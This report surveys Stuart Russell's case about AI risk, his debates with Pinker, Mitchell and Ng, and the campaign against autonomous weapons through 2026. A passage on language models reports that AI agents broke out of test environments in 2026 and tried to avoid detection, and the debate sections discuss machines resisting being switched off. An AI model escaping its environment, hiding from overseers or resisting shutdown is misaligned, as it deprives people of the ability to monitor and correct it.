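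The last lecture returned to the subject of control. The BBC recorded it in Newcastle and broadcast it on 22 December, according to UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021). The European Union had asked Russell whether Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics could become real law. He had answered that they were illogical and unworkable, and he offered his own three principles for designers instead. He thought companies would have good financial reasons to follow them, because a disaster would bring bad publicity and large payouts. But he saw that companies also gain by being first to market, so he wanted codes of conduct as well.

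APC doubted this ending. Russell expected governments to cooperate because they would gain more by sharing the benefits of AI than by competing for them, but APC pointed to the rivalry between the United States and China. It also noted that most countries in the global South have little say in how the technology develops.

The two middle lectures, on weapons and jobs, gave listeners more immediate reasons to care about AI, but they do not support the argument of the other two. A drone that kills its intended targets does what its owner wants, and so does a robot that replaces a house painter. Neither has a badly chosen objective in Russell's sense or resists correction. A listener could therefore accept everything Russell said on both subjects and still doubt that machines will escape control. Prospect's writer, who attended the first lecture, came close to this position. He called the regulation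 of autonomous weapons urgent but questioned whether anyone knows what general-purpose intelligence means.

Prospect also asked why anyone would want a single machine that can design bridges, cook for a hundred guests and teach a child to read, when separate tools would do. Russell's answer in the book is that human-level AI would be worth many trillions of dollars. Companies have since sided with him, at least commercially, by selling language models that do thousands of different tasks.

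### Russell's catalogue of bad arguments

Russell devoted one of the book's chapters, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", to the people who disagreed with him, and adapted it for a magazine as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Some of the arguments he lists are very weak. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another is that people can always switch a machine off, which he compares to beating AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares.

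The writer Kevin Kelly made a better argument, that intelligence has many dimensions and so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Russell answered that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees either. The reply works because one species can dominate another without being better at everything, as humans dominate chimpanzees, though it leaves open which abilities a machine would need to dominate humans.

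Russell attributes much of the opposition to tribalism, with researchers defending their field against what they take to be an attack. As evidence, he cites a report by AI100, a long-running Stanford study of the field, which stated that superhuman robots were probably not possible. He found it odd that AI researchers were defending AI by predicting that it would fail.

Russell ends by complaining that sceptics have not explained why superintelligent machines will "necessarily" remain under human control. This asks too much, because nobody can show that a machine that does not exist will necessarily behave well. Russell himself had written in 2014 that his side did not need to prove that disaster would happen. A sceptic only has to show that the danger is small enough to leave for later, or that the reasoning behind it is faulty. Among the best-known critics, Andrew Ng objected to the timing,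 Steven Pinker mostly to the logic, and Mitchell to both.

### Pinker on domination and foolish machines

Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, debated the matter with Russell on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He first argued, as LeCun and Zador do, that the fear of an intelligent machine wanting to dominate confuses intelligence with a drive produced by natural selection. Russell replied that he knew of no serious thinker on the subject who believed machines would have such a drive, so the two did not disagree on this point.

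Pinker also denied that a machine must protect itself to reach its goal. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings in defence of its colony. Neither example does much to weaken Russell's argument, which is that staying switched on usually helps a machine reach its goal, not that every machine values it above everything else. A phone does not plan, and the bee's death serves its colony, just as Russell's coffee robot would sacrifice itself if that got the coffee delivered.

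Pinker objected mainly to scenarios in which a machine causes a disaster as a side effect, for example by giving people tumours in order to find a cure for cancer. He called these scenarios self-refuting. He said that even a car has more than one purpose, since its designers add brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He argued that a machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be unintelligent, and that no sane engineer would give it control of the planet without testing it.

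Russell answered that the number of goals makes no difference. A machine with many goals has to trade them off, and those trade-offs amount to a single ranking of possible futures. A list of a thousand goals might still omit a million others. This is mathematically correct, but each added goal also rules out some bad plans, as the catalytic converter does. The dispute was therefore about how bad the remaining plans would be, much as it had been with LeCun.

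Russell used Intel's Pentium chip to show the limits of testing. Intel had tried billions of examples and still missed an arithmetic fault. (He said it was in multiplication, but the famous Pentium fault was in division.) A formal proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test, which is why Russell wants machines that are provably beneficial. He admitted that proving something about a machine's effects on the whole world would be far harder than proving that a chip divides correctly.

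Pinker then questioned whether the subject deserved the attention. If extinction is infinitely bad, he said, then any risk above zero justifies any expense, even the risk that toxic killer gerbils will evolve and nibble everyone to death. Russell asked whether Pinker would dismiss that worry if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils. The reply is effective because money and talent make a merely possible outcome more likely. But it includes no estimate of the risk, and without one nobody can say how much of what Pinker calls the "worry budget" the risk should get.

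Russell and Pinker both used nuclear power as an example, but for opposite purposes. Russell argued that because the industry paid too little attention to safety, accidents such as Chernobyl had deprived the world of most of the benefits of nuclear energy. He wrote in his article that the world added only about a tenth as much nuclear capacity each year from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before Chernobyl. Pinker blamed the same decline on exaggerated fear of accidents, and said that coal and oil kill far more people. The figures are consistent with both explanations, which together suggest that even an AI disaster that killed few people would deprive the world of some of AI's benefits, because the public reaction could be out of proportion to the harm.

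Near the end, Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either solve the problem or put very strong restrictions on further development. Pinker said he agreed with most of Russell's assessment and wanted reasonable precautions, but did not find the word "existential" helpful. They still differed on warnings. Russell was hopeful because he expected people to act on them, whereas Pinker thought warnings of this kind did harm by drawing clever people away from climate change and pandemics.

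### Mitchell on common sense

Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, discussed Russell's example of a machine that is told to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, argued that a machine so lacking in common sense could not have general intelligence. She wrote that human reasoning is bound up with emotions, desires and a sense of self, and she doubted that anyone could separate them. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would acquire its goals, and the values and social judgement that keep them in check, by living in human society. She acknowledged that she could not prove this.

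She also doubted that such a machine would keep a computer's speed and precision, and quoted Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 suggestion that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. Hofstadter was partly right, since early language models were unreliable at long sums, much as people are. Their developers got around this by giving them calculators.

Russell and Mitchell debated on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021, with Russell defending the motion that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time. According to the Computing Community Consortium, a body that promotes computing research, he argued that AI needed a new foundation and that nobody knew how long building it would take or how much time was left. Mitchell replied that seven decades of research had shown AI to be much harder than people thought. She was more concerned about surveillance, racial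 and gender bias, and the use of untrustworthy systems.

A listener concluded in the forum post *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* that Russell and Mitchell had meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the ability to influence the future in pursuit of many possible goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful and understanding what people really want. On this reading, a machine might lack intelligence in Mitchell's sense and still be dangerous because it had intelligence in Russell's, and the debate never addressed whether anyone could build such a machine.

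Mitchell also predicts that no machine can become very capable in the world without acquiring human values. Rodney Brooks made a similar claim, that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell answered that the program might understand them perfectly and still not count them as problems. He wrote that making a self-driving car a better driver will not lead it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. A commenter on the forum post compared this to people who discover that their parents wanted them to have different desires but keep their own.

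Language models have provided some evidence for each side. They learned a great deal of common sense from human writing, much as Mitchell expected of a machine embedded in human culture, and GPT-4o rejected the cancer experiment when Thorstad described it. But the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 tried to avoid detection, according to Bengio. That suggests they had information about what people would object to but acted anyway. Mitchell could reply that these systems lack general intelligence, but companies still deploy them, so her reply would preserve her definition without reducing the risk.

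Mitchell has stayed on the same side in public debate. In June 2023, at the Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* in Toronto, she and LeCun opposed the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, while Tegmark and Bengio argued for it.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng, a machine learning researcher who was then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, made the best-known objection about timing. He told a San Francisco conference in March 2016 that worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng was much more concerned about unemployment. A year later, Ng told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that sentient machines might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Russell's argument does not depend on sentience. Ng also said that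 the hype about evil robots was covering up the problem of lost jobs.

Russell replied that when to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as how far off the problem is. If superhuman AI were fifty years away and the safety work took sixty, people would already be ten years late. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also rejected the comparison with Mars, because hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people there, while companies spend enormous sums on making AI more capable. He argued that a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

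The asteroid comparison also has a weakness, because astronomers can calculate an orbit and know what they have to deflect, whereas people who start early on AI safety may prepare for the wrong kind of machine. Russell did this to some extent, as his proposed designs fit language models awkwardly. Early work can still be useful, but some of it will be wasted.

By December 2026 the timing objections looked much weaker. Mitchell had written in 2019 that general AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". In the 2020 podcast, Pinker complained that a digital assistant asked for nearby fast food other than McDonald's would list McDonald's restaurants. Chatbots now handle such requests easily. Russell was also too cautious. He agreed with Pinker in 2020 that the field would hit a wall unless it returned to older ideas about reasoning and knowledge, and he was reasonably confident of superintelligent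 AI only by the end of the century.

The leaders of the biggest AI companies are now convinced that machines will soon surpass human intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026). On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow development. More than 1,000 AI workers had already petitioned the US government, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported a voluntary slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported. A danger that AI's own builders think may be close is no longer comparable to crowding on Mars, although company leaders have often been too optimistic about their products and LeCun still disagrees with them about the timing. Even twenty years might be too short for the work Russell wants done.

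Ng has not changed his mind. Five days after Amodei's appeal, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Ng also considered the warnings a wave of public relations meant to shape regulation. He had told a US Senate forum the same in 2023. This objection concerns the companies' motives and does not depend on how soon superhuman AI arrives. It deserves attention when the warning comes from a company that strict rules might protect from smaller competitors, though a self-interested warning can still be correct. It applies less to Russell, who began warning in 2014 as a university professor, although his research center depends on donors who share his concern.

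## Small autonomous drones as weapons of mass destruction

Russell's critics argued about how far off superhuman machines were, but he was also warning of a danger that needs no scientific breakthrough. He thinks small drones that can find and kill people without a pilot should count as weapons of mass destruction, because one person could launch as many as they could afford.

Russell uses the United Nations' working definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. He compares it to a chess program. People write the program and press the start button, but the program chooses the moves, often in positions that nobody has seen before. The definition excludes remotely piloted drones. Russell doesn't object to automatic missile defences, whose targets are not people.

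### Deaths that depend on how many drones somebody buys

Campaigners against these weapons first worried about mistakes. Human Rights Watch, which asked Russell for his support in 2013, gave the example of a robot that shoots children because they are playing with toy guns. Russell (2022) came to see this emphasis as a strategic error. Better software should make such accidents rarer, and supporters of the weapons already argue that more accurate targeting will protect civilians. He worries more about weapons that kill exactly the people their owners intend to kill.

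Anyone who wants to kill a hundred thousand people with rifles has to recruit and command an army, because each rifle needs a person to aim it. Piloted drones have much the same limit, because each needs a pilot. If the drones need no pilots, the number of deaths depends mainly on how many drones the attacker buys. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Russell said that once machines make the decision to kill, "you can have as much death as you want". He compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each customer and the company buys more computers when it needs them.

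Nuclear weapons also let a few people kill many, but they are very hard to obtain and kill everyone within range. In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Russell told the House of Lords that a large drone attack could be as lethal as a hydrogen bomb, while the drones would spread as small arms do. He estimated that about 100 million AK-47 rifles are outside government hands. The attacker could also choose victims by age, sex or ethnicity and would leave no radioactive wasteland. Russell's article gives the example of killing every male aged 12 to 60 in a city. It adds that a drone war could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious line, whereas the first use of a nuclear weapon is impossible to miss.

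The claim about choosing victims is partly right. Software can roughly estimate a person's age and sex from a camera image, but it can't determine their religion and often can't determine their ethnicity. An attacker would need a list of faces or would have to accept many errors. People who commit genocide are seldom careful about errors, so this limitation offers little protection.

Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drones and terrorism, also counts large armed swarms as weapons of mass destruction, but for nearly the opposite reason. On the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he emphasised that nobody could fully control them. If 10,000 drones share information, one drone's mistake can become 10,000 mistakes. Better engineering would reduce the danger Kallenborn describes but increase the one Russell describes, because it would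 make the weapons better at killing the intended people. Russell said on the podcast that he had met a lot of resistance to the term "weapons of mass destruction" from people who reserve it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### What the numbers assume

Russell has suggested that a shipping container could hold a million small drones, a scenario he calls speculative. He told the Lords that each might cost as little as a landmine, or about £6. He also thinks a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards. At that price and success rate, a million drones would cost £6 million and kill 800,000 people, if each working drone found a different victim and nothing stopped it.

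The table below varies two of these assumptions. The £600 price and the 90% success rate for defences are illustrations and not Russell's figures.

| Price of each drone | Share that defences stop | Deaths for £6 million |
|---|---|---|
| £6 | none | 800,000 |
| £6 | 90% | 80,000 |
| £600 | none | 8,000 |
| £600 | 90% | 800 |

The attack in the last row would still be terrible, but it would kill only a thousandth as many people as the first. The £6 price looks very low for a machine that has to fly, see and make decisions, none of which a landmine does. However, the price matters much more for a terrorist group than for a rich state, which could spend £6 billion and bring the death toll in the last row back to 800,000. The argument about mass destruction therefore applies to large governments even if the drones are fairly expensive and the defences fairly good, but it applies to terrorists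 and small states only if the drones are cheap.

Russell added that an attacker worried about failures could send three drones instead of one. If each works 80% of the time, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But this assumes they fail for unrelated reasons, and a closed door or a net would probably stop all three.

Peter Lee, who taught politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, thought that selective killing by drone on a mass scale would be too expensive for terrorist groups and most armies. He pointed out that 850,000 people were murdered in Rwanda in three months in 1994, mainly with machetes and garden tools. The example shows that mass murder does not need advanced technology, but it also supports Russell's point, because killing so many people by hand took a very large number of killers, and autonomous drones would make them unnecessary.

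### *Slaughterbots*

Russell made this case to diplomats in Geneva in 2015 and afterwards decided that slides were not enough. He told Crowder that a very senior US Defense Department official had assured him, in all seriousness, that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the software in the *Terminator* films. Russell concluded that if this official did not understand the issue, probably nobody else did either.

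Russell wrote a one-page outline for *Slaughterbots*, a short film of just under eight minutes that came out on 12 November 2017. Space Digital, a production company, turned the outline into a script that kept little of the original, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the film. Russell's Berkeley center, CHAI, publicised the film in *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017) but did not make it.

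In the film, the head of an arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, dodges attempts to catch it and kills a dummy. He tells them that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that a $25 million order of these drones can kill half a city. For a city of a million people, that would be $50 per victim. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of the US Congress, and later student activists in several countries. At the end, Russell himself says that the film shows the results of combining and miniaturising technologies that already exist. The drones on screen were all computer-generated.

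According to Big Think, Russell showed the film that month in Geneva, at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots during UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI, however, thought the film's sales pitch was real. By late December the film had more than two million views. Russell was pleased that newspapers gradually began to illustrate the subject with stills from the film instead of pictures of Terminators.

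The Future of Life Institute released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, and it passed two million views in about a week. CHAI's *Future of Life Institute* credits the institute with producing it and lists Russell only as a member of the panel that discussed it. According to Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, the sequel shows a world in which any group can use such weapons against people it wants to kill. It also recommends the Red Cross's proposed treaty against autonomous weapons that target people.

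### The exchange with Paul Scharre

The most detailed criticism of the first film came from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who had earlier led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. In December 2017 he wrote that the film worked well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban, according to CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that the technology existed but thought the film made four assumptions that ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful", as quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018). The assumptions were that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments would fail to keep the weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists would be able to carry out large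 coordinated attacks.

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018 that they still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They also argued that Scharre's doubts about a ban conflicted with the historical record, and that expecting an unregulated arms race to make people safer was at best wishful thinking.

Scharre responded in February, welcoming the reply and observing that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible. CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) quotes his view that the remaining disagreements had as much to do with "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react to technology" as with science. That description is fair, so Russell's expertise in AI settles less of the dispute than his audiences may have assumed.

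Scharre wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or catch small drones, and he thought something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film. If larger drones blasted holes in walls to let the small ones in, defenders could add more layers. Russell had told Crowder a few weeks earlier that he knew of no effective countermeasure, although the Defense Department had been looking for one for more than a decade. A naval laser could destroy one fairly large drone at a time, but he doubted it could stop a big swarm. Defenders could use their own swarms, but they would have to station them almost everywhere somebody might attack.

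The war in Ukraine has since tested this question in Kherson, a city near the front. According to the flyingpenguin blog post *Kherson Killer Robots Versus the Four Human Safari Defenses*, the city has hung up old fishing nets and jams the drones' radio signals. The city says its combined defences destroy 80 to 95% of the drones launched at it. If that figure is accurate, it suggests that Scharre was right about cheap physical barriers. Such defences would still not make a city safe from a very large attack, because 5,000 of 100,000 drones would get through even if 95% were stopped. Kherson also had time to prepare, while the attacks in the film are on people who are not expecting a war.

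Jamming is also weak against drones that find their own targets with a camera, because it works by cutting a drone off from its pilot and these drones have no such link. Defenders can exploit other faults in them, however. Russell told the Lords that researchers had put barely visible markings on a plastic turtle and made an image-recognition program classify it as a rifle. He expected armies to use similar tricks to disguise tanks and make decoys.

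Scharre thought nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nothing stops them from driving cars into crowds. Russell agreed that they could make small numbers, but saw no reason for them to use autonomy, since human pilots would do the job better. Autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands of drones, and he did not believe that a group such as Islamic State could secretly build a factory for that many. He thought terrorists would get them as they get rifles, from arms markets that states and companies had already filled.

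Scharre expected governments to keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands. Governments have failed to do this with rifles but have done much better with fighter aircraft, and small drones would be closer to rifles in price and size. *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018) cites an attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one by three remote-controlled boats on an oil tanker in the Red Sea. Scharre predicted more such attacks, larger and more autonomous, but did not expect the groups behind them to achieve mass destruction.

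Kallenborn's evidence on the podcast mostly favours Scharre. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had perhaps a billion dollars but failed badly at making biological weapons. One member reportedly fell into a vat of what the cult believed was a deadly toxin and climbed out unharmed. Russell answered that no company sells biological weapons, but several already advertise autonomous ones, so a terrorist group would not have to make its own. Islamic State flew about 300 drones in a single month during the battle of Mosul, but it was fighting a war and had people to fly them.

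Scharre objected that a treaty would not stop terrorists from building crude weapons at home. He added that a ban might not even cover the drones in the film, which can distinguish between targets fairly well. His second point is a good argument against a treaty that only restates the laws of war, which already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. But Russell wants a new rule because the existing laws do not address accurate weapons in the wrong hands.

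Russell responded to concerns about home-made weapons by pointing to the treaty on chemical weapons. He told Crowder that anyone can look up the recipes, yet nobody mass-produces the weapons, because governments watch for large quantities and chemical companies have to check who their customers are. He wants a drone treaty to work the same way. It would stop factories from making the machines by the million, but would not try to control software, which he considers impossible to contain. Steve Wright of Leeds Beckett University, who debated the film with Lee, similarly argued that a ban would limit stockpiles even if a few weapons leaked out, and credited the landmine treaty with halving casualties.

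Piloted drones are difficult to tell from autonomous ones. An army can legally own any number of piloted drones, and Russell acknowledged to the Lords that it could make them autonomous with a software update after the inspectors had left. He suggested requiring that the computer on a piloted drone have no physical connection to its weapon, and that the number of drones stay in proportion to the number of piloting stations. These rules might have been acceptable in peacetime, but in a war with heavy jamming, an army that followed them would give up drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots, and neither side in Ukraine has much reason to do that.

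### Libya, 2020

Supporters of a ban often say that autonomous weapons have already hunted people in battle, and cite a UN report on Libya. In March 2020, with Turkish help, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli attacked those of General Khalifa Haftar. The United Nations (2021) panel that monitored the arms embargo wrote that Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish drone that dives onto its target and explodes. The panel added that these systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

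The word "or" matters because the unmanned aircraft included larger, remotely piloted ones, and the panel did not state which machine attacked whom. As GPB, an American public broadcaster, noted, the panel did not explicitly report that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone. A news article in the casebook of the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, makes the same point but also says the panel reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties". In the panel's text, that phrase seems to describe the forces' air-defence systems, not their soldiers.

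Kallenborn said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that the Kargu-2 clearly could attack people autonomously, but that it was unclear whether it had. Russell told the Lords that Turkey's ambassador had denied in Geneva in May 2023 that the Kargu was ever autonomous. Russell had kept a copy of the original advertisements, which said the drone could use face recognition to attack people autonomously. The advertisements are good evidence against the ambassador's denial, but they can't show how anyone used the drone in Libya.

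Campaigners claimed more than this evidence supports. Jones wrote in 2021 that slaughterbots "have been used on the battlefield". Russell wrote in 2022 that drones had "autonomously" hunted down the retreating troops, but the panel did not use that word to describe the attacks themselves. Even if Russell was right, the drones were larger than those in the film, apparently few in number, and used against soldiers.

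*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that drones like the Kargu would fail constantly in an environment as complicated as Libya's. Someone deployed them there anyway, which fits Russell's view that armies will not wait for these weapons to become as reliable as a self-driving car.

### Ukraine and the missing swarms

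In Ukraine, small drones have become cheap and common, much as the film suggested, but as of 2025 most military drones still needed human control. DSHR's Blog (2024) estimated that the war had made precise attacks ten to a hundred times cheaper, so that even individuals could afford them, but concluded that it had not yet produced slaughterbots. In 2023 Russell described piloted drones dropping grenades into trenches and helping artillery find targets, and he thought these drones were probably raising casualties among soldiers.

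Russell expected armies to want autonomy so that they could launch more weapons than they had pilots. Some autonomy has now arrived for another reason, which his argument does not emphasise. Jamming in Ukraine can cut a drone's radio link, and a drone with onboard vision can continue without it. Kallenborn identified this incentive on the podcast in 2021. Because of it, armies may develop most of the technology for a mass attack without planning one.

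Larger autonomous weapons also predate the film. Russell considers the Israeli Harop, a small aircraft that can circle for up to six hours looking for a target, to be autonomous. He said on the podcast that Azerbaijan had used one to destroy a bus reportedly carrying soldiers, though people still dispute why it attacked. But he estimates that a Harop is about 11 feet long, so a million of them would not fit in a container.

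Armed swarms have been slower to appear. Drones in a true swarm coordinate with one another, for example by sending one group to draw out air defences while others attack. Experts interviewed by The Cipher Brief thought such swarms were not yet ready for battlefield use but would be soon. Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger* reported that the US military tested more than 100 unarmed micro-drones together in 2016. Russell said in 2021 that the largest recent American demonstration he could remember had about 250. He knew of no demonstration in which 10,000 drones fought as a unit. His argument does not strictly require coordination, since many drones acting separately could also kill many people, although many of the drones would be wasted on the same targets.

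As of December 2026, no swarm has carried out a mass killing of selected civilians. Russell never gave a date for one. He told Crowder in 2017 that a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb could produce the weapons in less than two years, and repeated the estimate in 2021. No government is known to have run such a programme, so the estimate is untested. A sceptic commenting on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* asked why, if the drones were so cheap and feasible, nobody was publicly building them three years after the film.

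Russell told the Lords that most people in AI were surprised by the slow progress too. He attributed it partly to American policymakers' caution about breaking the laws of war with weapons that could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. He also thought it was partly due to AI researchers refusing to work on machines that decide to kill. Keith Scott, in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, a 2022 critique of Russell's BBC lecture on warfare, thought Russell had underrated this caution. Scott expected Western armies to use AI mainly for supplies and for sorting information, because they buy equipment slowly and under legal constraints. If caution explains the delay, there is reason for some optimism, but that caution may not survive a long war against a less careful enemy.

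So far, Scharre's forecast of more drone attacks with more autonomy, but without mass destruction, has matched events better than the film has. Yet the drone attacks on civilians in Kherson, which residents call a "human safari", show what Russell fears, because the attackers pick out people in the street much as the machines in the film do. But these drones have mostly had human pilots, so the number of pilots limits how many people they can attack at once.

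## The attempt to win a treaty on autonomous weapons

Russell wanted governments to outlaw autonomous armed drones before armies depended on them. Many scientists joined the effort in 2015 by signing an open letter. By 2026, after long talks at the United Nations in Geneva, governments had still not agreed to start negotiating a treaty.

### The open letter of July 2015

On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the Australian researcher Toby Walsh announced *Autonomous Weapons: An Open Letter from AI & Robotics Researchers*. More than 4,500 people in AI and robotics eventually signed it, along with some 26,000 others, including Hawking, Musk and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Russell was one of the most prominent signatories, but the Future of Life Institute hosted the letter and managed the list of signatures.

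The signatories thought these weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". They argued that an arms race was virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead. Autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. The researchers compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons, and worried that the public would turn against AI in general. They asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

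The January 2015 letter had asked only for research, so signing the weapons letter was a stronger commitment. LeCun still signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Russell's co-author Norvig. Supporting the letter did not require believing that machines will resist their owners, so people who disagreed about superintelligence could sign it.

The signatories did not define "offensive" or "meaningful human control", and diplomats have argued about the second phrase ever since. The signatories also based their case on stopping an arms race before it began. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross said that a race towards more autonomy was "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Supporters of a treaty now have the much harder task of persuading armies to give up or restrict weapons they already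 use.

### Russell's part in the diplomacy

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Russell spoke at the second, in Geneva in April 2015, three months before the open letter. Writing in *Nature* in May, he urged his colleagues to take a position on the weapons, as physicists had on nuclear arms. He returned to Geneva in November 2017 to show *Slaughterbots*, devoted one of his 2021 Reith Lectures to the subject, and gave evidence to the House of Lords in 2023.

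He was a guest at all of these events. Wareham, the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, points out in *Report on Activities* (2017) that only states may submit working papers to the CCW. States also make all of its decisions.

### How one country can stop a treaty

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 member states. It is a framework to which members have added five protocols, each with rules for one kind of weapon. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war, but members have not added a new protocol since 2003.

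Members decide by consensus, so one state can block a new protocol that the other 127 want. The same rule covers agendas, reports and the instructions given to expert groups, so a state that dislikes the direction of the talks can stop them long before anyone drafts a treaty.

A protocol binds only the states that join it. The one on blinding lasers had 111 members by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based largely on the official papers. Russia or the United States could therefore stay out and let other states make their own rules. They presumably object anyway because a protocol with a hundred members would make the weapons harder to justify, sell and share with allies.

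### From the expert group to the General Assembly

In December 2016 the members set up a formal expert group. Its first session was delayed until November 2017, partly because Brazil had not paid its dues since 2010. Wareham records that 86 countries attended and 22 supported a ban by the end of the meetings. The United States and Britain thought it was too early for a ban, and Israel called the weapons futuristic. France and Germany proposed a non-binding declaration instead.

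In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people cannot pass their responsibility to a machine. The principles create no new obligations and are worded loosely enough for opponents of a treaty to cite in their favour. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the group, the United States said that principle (h) recognises that the technology can help armies comply with humanitarian law. The principle itself only says that states should consider such uses.

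After that, the group's mandate changed by a few words at a time. The 2021 mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), which Stop Killer Robots said fell "shockingly short" of what was needed. In 2023 the members asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording that the group's Dutch chair called a carefully crafted formula (Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

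Supporters also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons on 22 December 2023, and its disarmament committee has voted on a new text every autumn since.

| Committee vote | States in favour | What the resolution added |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | Urged the expert group to finish early, preferably by the end of 2025 |
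| 2025 | 156 | Asked it to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | Called on CCW members to "advance to negotiations" |

Five states voted against the 2023 resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute (2024), and five voted against a much stronger one on 29 October 2026. Maintaining support for the stronger request was an achievement. But the United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against the 2026 one, as did Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China abstained. The resolutions are recommendations, so a majority vote in New York cannot overrule a state that objects at the talks in Geneva.

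### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its description of an autonomous weapon is close to Russell's working definition, but it excludes a weapon if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment to strike. A drone sent out with a list of faces would probably still count, because the machine decides when to strike.

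The group asked states to keep such weapons under responsible human command and to limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation. It also said that operators should be able to switch the weapons off where feasible, and that states should guard against biased data and people trusting a machine's judgement too much.

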